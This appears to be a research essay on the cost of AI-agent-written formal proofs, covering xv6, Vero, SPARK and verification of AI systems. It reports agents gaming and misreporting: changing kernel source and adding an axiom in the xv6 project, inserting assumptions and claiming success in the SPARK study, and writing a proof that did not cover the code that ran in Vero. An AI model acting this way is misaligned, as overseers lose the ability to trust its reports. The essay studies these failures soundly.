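- **Existing tools.** The proof builds on Iris, a mature framework for concurrent separation logic, and on the published processor model. The seL4 team had to spend 9 person-years on tools and libraries. Proof methods improved a lot between 2009 and 2026, so some of the saving would have come without agents.
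- **A simpler product.** xv6 is for students to read. seL4 is a fast, general kernel for real products.
- **A narrower final theorem.** seL4's proof relates all of the verified code to a full specification of what the kernel does. The xv6 proof includes detailed specifications of the system calls, but its final theorem covers console output for a short list of commands, and a new application would need its own proof.

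Others make the saving look too small:

- **Framework building.** The 102 days include the general framework, about 265,000 lines of proof that do not concern xv6 in particular. Another kernel for the same processor could reuse much of it.
- **Wider scope.** seL4's proof covers one core, mostly with interrupts off, and leaves out devices that write directly to memory. The xv6 proof covers eight cores, interrupts during kernel code, a disk that writes to memory, a file system and power failures. It also covers the seven user programs. The paper's first version, from early September, reported 77 days for the kernel alone.
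- **Code not designed for proof.** The seL4 team designed its kernel with verification in mind. Nobody had done that for xv6, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich mostly made the proof fit the code. Apart from fixing bugs, they changed little, for example removing a debugging feature that read shared data without taking the proper locks.

These differences are too large to credit agents with the full factor of thirty. They probably do not explain all of it either, because the four that favor xv6 would together have to account for a factor of thirty after allowing for its wider scope. The xv6 proof does not quite refute Heiser's 2025 doubts about a much cheaper repeat of seL4, because xv6 is a teaching system, but it comes closer than he probably expected.

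Lines of proof would have been an even worse guide to effort than lines of code. Agents wrote about 1.27 million of the 1.6 million lines of proof, and tools generated the rest. At the seL4 team's rate of about 15,000 lines per person-year, the agents' share would have taken 84 person-years. Their proofs are long partly because Kaashoek and Zeldovich had them spell out each step, which makes checking faster than calling general search procedures. Proof length tracked effort well within the seL4 team, but an agent can write a long proof almost as easily as a short one.

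### Where the time went

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification. Most of the difficulty was in deciding what to prove.

One example was the claim that the kernel can safely run any user program. The agent assigned to it began writing lemmas about every instruction a program might execute and every possible content of its memory, and the list kept growing. The version that worked describes a single processor cycle. After any cycle, either the program is still running and can reach only its own memory, or control has passed to the kernel's handler. Applying this repeatedly covers programs of any length. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed three attempts to find this version, and three each for address translation and for the file system's behaviour after crashes.

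They describe several such spirals, some lasting days, and blame their own instructions, which they had written without fully understanding the problems. Each time, they stopped the agent, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. The discarded work was part of the cost of finding the right specification, and they learned from it where the difficulties were. Sometimes they deliberately asked an agent to prove a rough specification that they expected to fail, to see which cases broke it. A team paying people to write the proofs could rarely afford to do this.

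The agents were also poor at inventing abstractions. In the file system, they wrote every specification in terms of the bytes in disk blocks, which made the specifications long and fragile. The agents could finish the proofs only after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce abstractions for a file record, a directory and a directory tree. People also had to supply abstractions for interrupts, each process's stack and address translation, and to decide which code owned which shared data.

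Changing an existing specification was slow because the change spread to every file that relied on it. When the two of them started on the echo theorem, their system call specifications were too weak to support it. They strengthened the specifications one problem at a time, and each round took about an hour.

Work went much faster when agents reviewed a design before trying to prove it correct. One agent had spent about two days revising its plan for the buffer cache, where the kernel keeps copies of disk blocks in memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then had two other agents review the plan. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the first agent completed the proof in about two hours.

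Some failures were more worrying than delays. The xv6 function ialloc picks a free file record on the disk for a new file, and the proof has to show that no other process can interfere with the record before the function finishes. An agent that could not show this changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work. On another attempt, it added an axiom, assuming what it could not prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the code change because the agent had no permission to change the official copy of xv6, and the axiom because an automatic report lists every axiom that the final theorem uses.

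The claim turned out to be false. Another function, iput, marked a file record as free before it had finished using the record, so a new file could take it too early and the record could be lost until the next reboot. The agents fixed this and then completed the proof, which was still difficult. The project found ten bugs in the kernel, one in the search program grep and two in the processor model and its translation into Lean. Some of the time spent on stuck proofs was therefore debugging, which an ordinary project would do later or not at all.

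The most serious mistake was in a theorem that Rocq had accepted. Near the end of the kernel proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to archive the notes for finished work, expecting that to be all of them. The agent replied that crash safety was not finished. According to its notes, the existing crash-safety theorem was vacuous because it assumed that every reboot restored the disk's original contents, rather than leaving what was there when the power failed. The theorem was true, but it gave no assurance about files after a crash.

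An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither of them had read in full. By the end, the project had 165,505 lines of such notes. Proof checking catches bad proofs but does not show whether a theorem is worth having. A budget for agent-written proofs should therefore include time for a close reading of the final theorem, preferably by someone who did not work on the project. Carefully reading 4,627 lines of definitions is expensive, and lower token prices do not reduce that cost.

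### Repairing the proof

Even a small edit to xv6 can break proofs throughout the kernel, because recompiling shifts the addresses of functions and data. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that people would be willing to repair so many proofs after every change. Agents made these repairs 26 times during the project, and the transcripts have timings for 25 of them.

| Update to the xv6 kernel | Agent time |
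|---|---|
| Fastest | 2 minutes |
| Median | 35 minutes |
| Slowest | 12.2 hours |
| All 25 together | 39.5 hours |

The median update took two prompts. All 25 updates used 1.8% of the agents' running time, which comes to about $900 at Opus 5.5 rates, or an average of $36 per update. At ten minutes per prompt, an average update took about an hour of a person's time.

The slowest update added a check to the C code, so the agent had to change a specification as well as the addresses. Changes to the processor model followed the same pattern. Two small ones took 0.8 and 1.7 hours, and one that affected the proofs about address translation took 10.9 hours. As with seL4, the size of a change mattered less than whether it affected the invariants.

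Small repairs clearly take far less effort now than they did for the seL4 team, which needed two to three days to re-verify a small local optimisation. There is much less evidence about major redesigns. Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured each update from the request to the commit that adopted the new kernel, so their figures probably leave out later work on specifying new features. None of the updates is known to be as disruptive as seL4's reply capabilities, which took about a person-year to re-verify. Some updates also happened before the proof was complete, when there was less to repair.

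A full rebuild of the Rocq proof takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, and the agents' running time includes long waits for Rocq. After finishing the Rocq version, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate all of it into Lean, with far less supervision than the original needed. The Lean version is about half as long and takes about a fifth of the time to check.

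## What AI agents spend on proofs across many programs

The xv6 proof is one finished project, so it cannot show how often such attempts fail or how widely their costs vary. In 2026, researchers also ran AI agents on collections of programs. The most useful records include what the researchers spent on failed attempts.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest collection is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with the verification start-up Theorem. Zeldovich, who worked on xv6, co-wrote it. Claude agents proved that test programs for 123 open-source libraries cannot crash.

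The team avoided writing specifications by reusing something that developers had already written. Many open-source projects maintain a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds random bytes into a library so that a testing tool can watch for crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the pipeline turns a harness into a theorem:

1. It compiles the harness and the library into one program for a RISC-V processor, with added checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash.
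2. It combines this program with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB.
3. A Claude agent writes the proof in Rocq. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched version.

An agent could cheat by patching out code that might crash, so the pipeline penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. The team also audits the patches.

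The agents worked on 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That program needed about 33 lines per instruction, compared with about 183 for xv6. The difference is probably because the claim that a program never crashes is much weaker than the xv6 theorem.

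At Opus 5.5 prices, the xv6 agents cost about four cents per line of proof they wrote. At that rate, a 600,000-line proof would cost about $23,000. This is a weak extrapolation, because length is a poor measure of an agent's work and all 239 proofs share the same models of the processor and Linux. Lim and colleagues list token cost among the things that must improve before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

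That estimate would have been higher a few months earlier. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs 20% less than Opus 5 for ordinary input and output and 60% less for cached text (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic says typical jobs cost about 40% less overall, because the model also uses fewer tokens. Cached text is most of the bill for proofs, so a dollar forecast made in August could be twice the actual cost by October. It is safer to forecast tokens and convert them at the latest price.

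The theorems cover only what each harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads a stream of data in chunks. If a stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read should return the remaining 24. It copies 40 instead, running 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so an agent can correctly prove that the harness never crashes. The example does not show how many of the 123 libraries contain such a bug. The proofs also apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs, while most people run these libraries on other processors.

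### Forty-three repositories and a 90-minute limit

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller benchmark, but it reports the cost of failed attempts. It contains parts of 43 real software repositories, translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. In one version of the task, the agent writes the code and proves that it meets every specification. In the other, the agent receives working code and writes only the proofs. Each run stops after 90 minutes, and a repository counts as finished only if the agent has proved all its specifications.

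The table shows the first version of the task. The two GPT-5.5 rows are the same model at different reasoning effort settings.

| Agent | Total spent | Repositories finished | Spending per finished repository | Spending per proved specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | $2,865 | 27 | $106 | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,983 | 8 | $248 | $1.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $633 | 2 | $317 | $0.50 |
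| GPT-5.5, medium effort | $928 | 2 | $464 | $0.53 |

The medium setting cost a third as much as the very high one, but more than four times as much per finished repository. It did well on easy specifications but rarely proved the hard ones. Even the best agent, which proved 87% of the specifications, finished only 63% of the repositories. The number of proved specifications matters little to a customer who needs the whole program verified.

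The dollar figures are uncertain because 223 of the 344 runs in both versions hit the time limit before reporting their cost, and Ye and colleagues estimated those costs from the running time. Newer models would probably finish more repositories.

Vero's programs are also tiny. The best agent's median solution had about 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. The xv6 kernel has about 100 times as much code, and the metered bill for its proof at Opus 5.5 prices was more than 450 times as large. Those two points imply a scale exponent of about 1.3, but the models, theorems and programs differ too much for that estimate to be very reliable.

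### Why the cost of a success is not the cost of succeeding

The best agent's median finished run cost $43, counting both versions of the task. Including failed runs, which a funder also pays for, raises the cost to $106 per finished repository, so an estimate based only on success stories would be too low.

The arithmetic is simple if every attempt has the same chance of success. In the first version, the best agent's attempts cost about $67 each, and 63% of them succeeded:

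$67 ÷ 0.63 = $106

The formula assumes that a failed repository has the same 63% chance of success when retried. Vero's results contradict this. The same agent, when given working code, finished 6 of the 16 repositories it had failed before. Retrying those 16 costs about $1,100 at the average cost of such a run, or $180 per new success. The other three agents spent $7,700 on the two versions combined and finished no repository that the best agent had missed. Every agent failed the same ten repositories in both versions.

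Unfinished runs would have cost more without the 90-minute time limit. Even with it, the median unfinished run cost more than the median finished one for three of the four agents ($53 against $43 for the best agent). The ten repositories that no agent finished, 23% of the total, took only 23% of the spending because the limit cut those runs short. The cost of a stopped run is a lower bound on the cost of finishing, which for these ten could be $200 or any larger amount.

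The best agent succeeded on 27 repositories, 25 of them in the first 45 minutes. Continuing with the 18 repositories still unfinished at that point cost up to about $480, assuming each cost as much as a typical unfinished run. This produced two more successes, at up to about $240 each. A funder with many small programs should probably stop early and spend the money on a better model or a better specification.

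The programming-language project Fiducia describes running Claude on a Rocq proof without such a limit. The attempt lasted about four days, including nights, and cost about $3,000. The agents went through more than 3,000 rounds of writing, compiling and fixing. Their scripts were often close to working, but five intermediate results still had no proof at the end.

By contrast, Zoe Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The work took 94.5 hours, also about four days, and produced a complete proof of about 6,000 lines. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related proof, which Paraskevopoulou gave the agent as a template. The template may explain much of the difference between the two outcomes. A funder could not have told from the time spent which project was about to succeed.

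### How predictable the bill is

One way to measure how much a job's cost varies by chance is to repeat the job, and Vero comes close to this by setting two versions of each task. The best agent finished 33 repositories in at least one version but only 19 in both. Some of the 14 split results arose because one version has the agent write its own code, which lets it choose code that is easy to prove correct, and the rest are probably due to chance.

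Task size is a poor predictor of the result. Several runs finished a repository with 191 specifications, while all eight runs failed to finish a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) with 23. Every run proved the same 17 of these and failed on the same six. Each of the 17 describes a single call, for example that only the owner can empty the account. The six describe every state the blockchain could reach, so the agent has to find an invariant.

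An engineer could have spotted that difference by reading the specifications before anyone spent money. The seL4 researchers had less to go on, because they could measure their best predictor of proof size only after the proof was complete. But the smart contract is an unusually clear case. Across Vero, specifications that use one of the supplied helper definitions failed 14.9 percentage points more often than others in the same repository, and those that call one function repeatedly failed 11.7 points more often. These signals could help rank specifications by risk, but not set a price.

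Costs are also concentrated within projects. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes ACCORD, a system in which agents prove that C libraries meet their requirements. In every benchmark, three functions accounted for at least 67% of the tokens spent on function proofs. Long proofs need more rounds of revision, and each round repeats a slow check. The xv6 repairs were similarly uneven. A team that has proved most of its functions may therefore still have most of its spending ahead.

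Vero has no advance forecasts, so its costs can't be compared directly with human overruns, but they are skewed. The best agent's runs cost $68 on average and the median run cost between $43 and $53, so the mean was 1.3 to 1.6 times the median, even though the time limit cut off the longest runs. For the IT projects with heavy-tailed costs, the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8 and the median was 1.0. Because the IT ratio compares each project with its own estimate, it removes differences in size, which Vero's figure includes. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether agents or people are easier to forecast.

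A fixed token budget caps the cost of a proof attempt, so the main uncertainty is whether the agent will finish the proof. In Vero, 37% of the best agent's runs cost money but did not deliver a verified repository.

### Supervision in the SPARK study

Tokens may be the smaller part of the cost. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote security software in SPARK, the restricted form of Ada that Praxis used for Tokeneer. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. The collection has about 78,000 lines and includes encryption routines and an encrypted chat program. SPARK's prover completed all 49,280 of the small proofs required.

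Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model charges. At $100 an hour, the supervision cost roughly ten times as much as the model charges.

Philipp estimates that agents reduced the human effort by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate comes from one module, FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable version, while supervising the agents took about six hours, a factor of 40. Philipp halves this to allow for review and for preparing the agents' instructions, and calls the comparison illustrative only. The factor would probably be smaller if the comparison were with a senior developer.

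Tokeneer is a crude second check. Praxis produced 38 lines per person-day over the whole project. One of Philipp's three modules, a prototype of the SSH protocol for secure remote login, has 3,800 lines. Even if it had taken all 16 hours, the rate would be 1,900 lines per eight-hour day, or 50 times the Tokeneer rate. But Praxis also wrote a full formal specification, while for SSH the prover showed only the absence of run-time errors such as reading past the end of an array. Most of the collection has only this weaker guarantee, though the hash functions, the AES cipher and a few other parts have proofs that they compute the right answer.

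The difference matters, because the agents made mistakes in two of the three modules that passed every proof:

- **FrodoKEM.** The scheme comes in several sizes. The agent packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size and wrong for the larger ones. The smallest size also passed its official tests. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the fault.
- **SSH.** The agent swapped two inputs while calculating the encryption keys. The opening exchange did not depend on the swapped order, so the connection seemed to work. The first encrypted message then failed against OpenSSH, a standard implementation. Nobody had written down the order of the inputs as a property to prove.

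The agents also gamed the prover. On the third module, an agent unable to complete a proof inserted statements that made the prover assume the missing facts, then reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent began marking code as outside the scope of proof instead. An automatic ban on such marking would not work, because some code, such as the code for network connections, legitimately belongs outside that scope. A person has to review each case, and that time belongs in the budget.

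### Paying for the right specification

The cost of preparing Vero gives a rough price for specifications. People spent between several hours and a few days on each repository, plus about $60 of model use. At $100 an hour, five hours would cost $500 and three working days would cost $2,400, while the best agent spent $106 per finished repository. Much of that human time went into translating code to Lean, which a company verifying its own software might avoid. But Ye and colleagues had existing documentation and tests to work from, and 13 of the repositories already had formal specifications.

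While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was false, impossible to meet or in conflict with another. This exposed 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories, after human reviewers had approved them. Most had a mistranslated definition or left out a necessary condition. In one pair, no program could meet both specifications, because the first required a decoder to treat the "=" character as padding and the second required it to reject a range of characters that included "=".

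Two agents searched for these faults. One found 33 and the other 30, with 25 in common, so together they found 38. If they searched independently, the usual formula for estimating a hidden population (33 × 30 ÷ 25) puts the total at about 40, which means they missed about two. Some faults are easier to find than others, so the true number is probably higher. This kind of audit is cheap and worth copying, but it cannot find a specification that is true but too weak.

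In Vero, for example, one task is to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. An efficient method for this has existed for decades, but three of the four agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, which made the proof much easier. For 20 workers, the program would have to consider more than two quintillion assignments. The program still meets every specification because none of them covers speed.

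Another agent, asked to find the shortest route through a network, wrote a proof that did not cover the code that ran. It defined the answer as whatever number satisfied the specification, which made the proof trivial, and told Lean to run a real route-finding algorithm instead. The algorithm gave the same answers as the reference program on all 20,440 test networks, so ordinary testing would not have caught this. Ye and colleagues now reject any submission that uses this feature of Lean.

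People also have to check whatever the proof takes for granted. For the 123 libraries, that includes the models of the processor and Linux, as well as Rocq itself and the compiler that built it. Most of this checking only has to be done once, because all the proofs share these components, but someone has to judge each library's harness separately. The software a proof relies on can also have bugs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of the zlib compression library revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use.

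Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that cheaper proofs have moved the bottleneck to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but Vero's preparation hours and Philipp's faults support the argument. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, reports from a programmer's perspective that writing a program and its proof with an agent was considerably faster than writing both by hand, but no faster than writing the program alone. One obstacle was that the code for reading input has no simple specification, unlike the program's core, a solver for logic problems.

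Agents can also help write specifications, though better specifications may make the proofs more expensive. Lim and colleagues had agents study the code and documentation of 29 libraries and write new harnesses that allow any legal sequence of calls, which the researchers then checked by hand. With such a harness, an attempted proof of their invented library exposes the second-read bug. But the prover has to reason about arbitrarily long sequences of calls and all the state the library keeps between them. They have published the harnesses as open challenges, so the cost of proving them is still unknown.

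## Estimating the cost of assurance for AI models themselves

A trained language model usually has neither a meaningful line count nor a statement of what the software must do, the two things an estimate for xv6 could start from. The number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, is the obvious substitute for a line count and is easy to look up, but it is a poor guide to the work of assurance. The same model needs far more assurance when it controls a company's servers than when it answers questions about opening hours.

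Specifications are the harder problem. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a University of Pennsylvania workshop report, safety for chatbots depends on context and is less well defined than for robots and other control systems. An answer about drug doses may be fine for a nurse but dangerous for someone in a crisis. Even the smaller task of specifying what data a machine-learning component needs is a research gap, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

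Mike Dodds opens Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) by writing that "some things are difficult, and some things are merely expensive." Software effort records mostly describe expensive work. Writing a formal specification of "will not deceive its users" is difficult, and nobody knows how to finish it, so estimators can't account for it by raising an effort multiplier.

What a cost model should take as input therefore depends on what someone is trying to assure:

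| Object of assurance | Closest thing to size | Effect of retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the network itself | Parameters, and the range of inputs covered | The old proof no longer applies |
| The software that runs or confines the model | Lines of code and length of the specification | The proof still holds if the software is unchanged |
| The model's behaviour, through tests and expert review | Number of claims, and how rare a failure must be | Most tests have to run again |

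### Proofs about the network

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a statement about a network's output holds for every input in some range. A typical statement is that an image classifier gives the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. More than a dozen such tools exist, with a shared specification language and an annual competition. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper in favour of formal methods for AI, proposes using them both to prove safety properties of trained models and to steer models towards those properties during training.

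A tiny network shows where the cost of assurance comes from. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two units. Each unit outputs the number it receives if that number is positive, and zero otherwise. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose the claim to be verified is that this sum never exceeds 1.5.

A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. A more careful method splits the problem into cases. If x is positive, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the sum is −x. Either way, the sum is at most 1, which proves the claim.

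Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases a verifier has to check. Twenty such units can give about a million cases, and 300 can give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers usually check far fewer cases than this because they compute tighter bounds, which settle whether many units are on or off. But a wider range of inputs leaves more units undecided, and in a deep network, loose bounds in one layer make the next layer's bounds looser.

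In the worst case, doubling the number of undecided units in a network squares the number of cases to check. Nothing in the software record grows this way. Under a parametric model, doubling the size of the software multiplies the effort by a fixed factor, even if the scale exponent is 2.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to be useful. He also considers a proof's conclusions irrelevant if the proof treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the computer adds first. His objection seems too strong when the margin is wide, as in the tiny network, where the true maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.5, but it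 is serious when a result depends on small differences after billions of operations.

AI agents have made software proofs much cheaper, but this is weak evidence that the cost of verifying neural networks will fall as steeply. Donaldson (2026), who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, is optimistic about agents writing proofs in a proof assistant, which he compares to programming. He is less sure that AI fundamentally changes automatic verification, because a clever model cannot reduce the number of states a tool has to cover, though agents can tune the tools and speed up research on better algorithms. The same reasoning should apply to the cases a tool has to cover in a neural network.

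### Certificates for neural controllers

Small networks that control machines are a more promising target than chatbots, but still a hard one. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann warns that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She favours training a certificate, a mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find and whose existence implies that the network has the required property.

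The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If a controller halves the distance x to the target at each step, x² falls to a quarter of its value each time, so the system must approach the target. For a complicated controller, engineers can train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function, then use a checker to look for states where the number fails to fall. They add any such states to the training data and train again.

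Some certificates limit the probability of an accident instead. Suppose a quantity is never negative and, on average, never rises from one step to the next. If it starts at 1 and is at least 1,000 in every dangerous state, the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1 in 1,000.

Both kinds of certificate need a mathematical description of how the system changes over time. Engineers have one for a power grid, although it is never perfect. Nobody has one for a chatbot, because the system includes the person it is talking to. A budget for certifying a controller should include the cost of building and checking the description, and the closest guide to that cost is probably past engineering work on the same machine.

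### The software around the model

Much of the software around a model is ordinary code whose requirements people can write down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests proving, for example, that an AI agent can act only within approved systems, that access controls limit what it can read or write, and that the system enforces its limits on outgoing data. The same serving program can run different sets of parameters, so the cost of verifying it need not grow with the model's size.

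The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made the largest change of plan in this area. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes to do.

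By May 2026, according to Ammann, who directs the programme, AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building proof tools. Ammann also thought international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the original three-part plan and widened the applications part to include projects purely about computer security.

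The 2024 plan partly forecast where money would be needed, and within about two years it had proved wrong about a large item. General-purpose models had improved enough that specialising one looked like a poor use of £18 million. Ammann still calls the rate of progress uncertain and plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious. That seems wise for any budget in this area, and it is a reason not to fix the split between tools, models and people several years ahead.

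The new plan also funds work that standard estimation formulas leave out. This includes better ways for people to write and audit specifications, and research on how the people affected should decide what level of risk is acceptable. That question barely arises for a kernel, but for an AI that manages a power grid or a clinic's waiting list, settling it could take longer than the proof.

ARIA funded Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, through its 2026 call on cybersecurity. Donaldson and his collaborators aim to use AI agents and proof assistants to build verified software for serving language models. Flaws in such software could let an attacker shut down a service that many organisations depend on, or leak one customer's data to another whose requests run on the same graphics processor (GPU).

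Serving software has an unusually clean specification, in Donaldson's view. At each step, a language model computes its prediction of the next token from its parameters and the tokens so far, and this calculation is a well-defined mathematical function. A simple program could follow the definition directly but would be slow. Real servers take several shortcuts:

- **Continuous batching** adds and removes customers' requests from a group while the group is running.
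- **Prefix caching** reuses earlier work when several requests begin with the same text.
- **Paged attention** stores intermediate results in small blocks of memory that the server can move around.

The Keystone team wants to prove that a fast server with these features still computes the same function. The proof would fail if, for instance, the server attached one customer's cached work to another customer's request.

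Rounding probably makes this specification less simple than it sounds. Batching can change the order in which a processor adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the result. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, this may change which one the model picks. The team will have to say how much difference it allows or specify the rounding exactly, and either could add a lot of work.

A proof about a server also needs a model of the GPU, just as the xv6 proof needed one of the processor. Others are building parts of such a model. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the start-up SF-Tensor is using Lean to formalise PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's chips, so that it can prove GPU programs correct.

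### How much surrounding software is affordable

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* offers an explicit forecast for software proofs. It takes seL4 as its reference, rounded to 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, and assumes that effort grows with the square of code size:

effort = 20 person-years × (lines ÷ 10,000)² ÷ AI speed-up

The forecast's ceiling is 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into Linux. Under that ceiling, a project of about 100,000 lines might be feasible without AI, 500,000 with a tenfold speed-up and a million with a hundredfold one. According to the forecast, speed-ups of three to ten times are most plausible over the next few years without a major push.

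That range looked too low within months. The xv6 proof took roughly a thirtieth of the effort that seL4's rates imply, though agents account for only part of the reduction. But if effort grows with the square of program size, a thirtyfold speed-up allows a program only about five and a half times as large for the same effort.

The forecast depends more on the assumption that effort grows with the square of program size than on the exact speed-up. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to keep customers' programs apart in its cloud, has about 50,000 lines of code and could confine an AI agent in the same way. With a thirtyfold speed-up, the formula gives about 17 person-years for Firecracker. If effort grew in proportion to size instead, the estimate would be 3.3. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because the forecast is based on only one reference project and leaves out the effort of writing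 the specification.

Reducing the amount of software is a safer way to save money than relying on a favourable scaling exponent. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities for running AI models with minimal, purpose-built features, and with formal methods for the components that need high assurance. The software is fixed, outside connections are limited and few people have physical access. These restrictions make the design unsuitable for most customers, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software should also avoid most of the maintenance that made seL4's proof expensive.

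None of this assures the model's own behaviour. If a model gives deceptive answers, a perfectly verified server will still deliver them. But confinement can limit the damage, for example by preventing the model from reaching networks it might attack.

### Whether cheap proofs would be enough

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want to go further and prove that an AI system's effects on the world are acceptable. Their framework has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. Much of the optimism about this approach rests on AI making proofs cheap. There is good evidence for that in software, including Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes as far as claiming that verification, once an overhead, is now essential for productivity because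 AI writes code too fast for people to rely on it otherwise. Its evidence is one metered project by one formal-methods specialist, who does not claim that the result generalises.

Hatfield-Dodds replies that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each sequence they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't understand what much human genetic material does, so there is no adequate model from which to start the proof, and writing proofs faster wouldn't change that.

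Andrew Dickson makes a related argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He compares guaranteed safe AI with the simulations that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in a bridge. Engineers use those models for fairly narrow questions, whereas proponents of guaranteed safe AI add a formal safety specification and hope for very strong proofs about the result. He thinks the difficulty is in modelling the world, and that cheaper proofs don't remove it.

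How much this affects the total cost depends on the share spent on proofs. If AI made proofs a hundred times cheaper and changed nothing else, the total would fall by 89% where proofs had been 90% of the cost, but by less than 10% where they had been 10%. Proofs and tools took about 88% of seL4's effort and the formal specifications about 2%, so seL4 is close to the best case for savings. For a proof about a chatbot's effects on its users, modelling those users would probably be most of the cost, if it could be done at all.

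Engineers can design systems so that verification is possible, instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. An untrusted AI can also submit a proof with each program or design, which a small trusted checker accepts or rejects. This approach works well when the requirement concerns the program itself, but much less well when it concerns harm elsewhere. For example, an agent that may send ordinary requests to other computers could trigger an unknown flaw in one of them, and ruling that out would require a model of every computer it could reach.

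The two sides agree more on practical work than this dispute suggests. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, and ARIA has turned first to cybersecurity. ARIA still funds theory for modelling physical and uncertain systems, and its reason for retreating was not that it thought world models were hopeless. But for the next few years, cost forecasts are possible only for projects with a specification.

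Hatfield-Dodds argues that even excellent verified software would leave risks from trained models. Hand-designed software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using trained models. Releasing AI only as a tool that gives advice doesn't avoid the issue, because a user can put the tool in a loop that carries out the advice. Someone therefore has to assess the models themselves by other means.

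### Testing, expert review and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one possible kind of evidence, and expert judgement as another for when test data or models are incomplete. Experts may review the safeguards, work through imagined failures in a tabletop exercise, or make estimates in a Delphi study, where they answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

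Expert review takes people's time, so in principle an organisation could estimate its cost from records of earlier reviews. The cost of random testing is easier to estimate. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, provided the tests resemble real use. The number of tests needed therefore depends on how rare failures must be. The table assumes that each test uses 20,000 output tokens at $25 per million, and that a person at $100 an hour reads a random 1% of the transcripts, spending six minutes on each. It leaves out the cost of designing the tests and the cost of input tokens.

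| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Model charges | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
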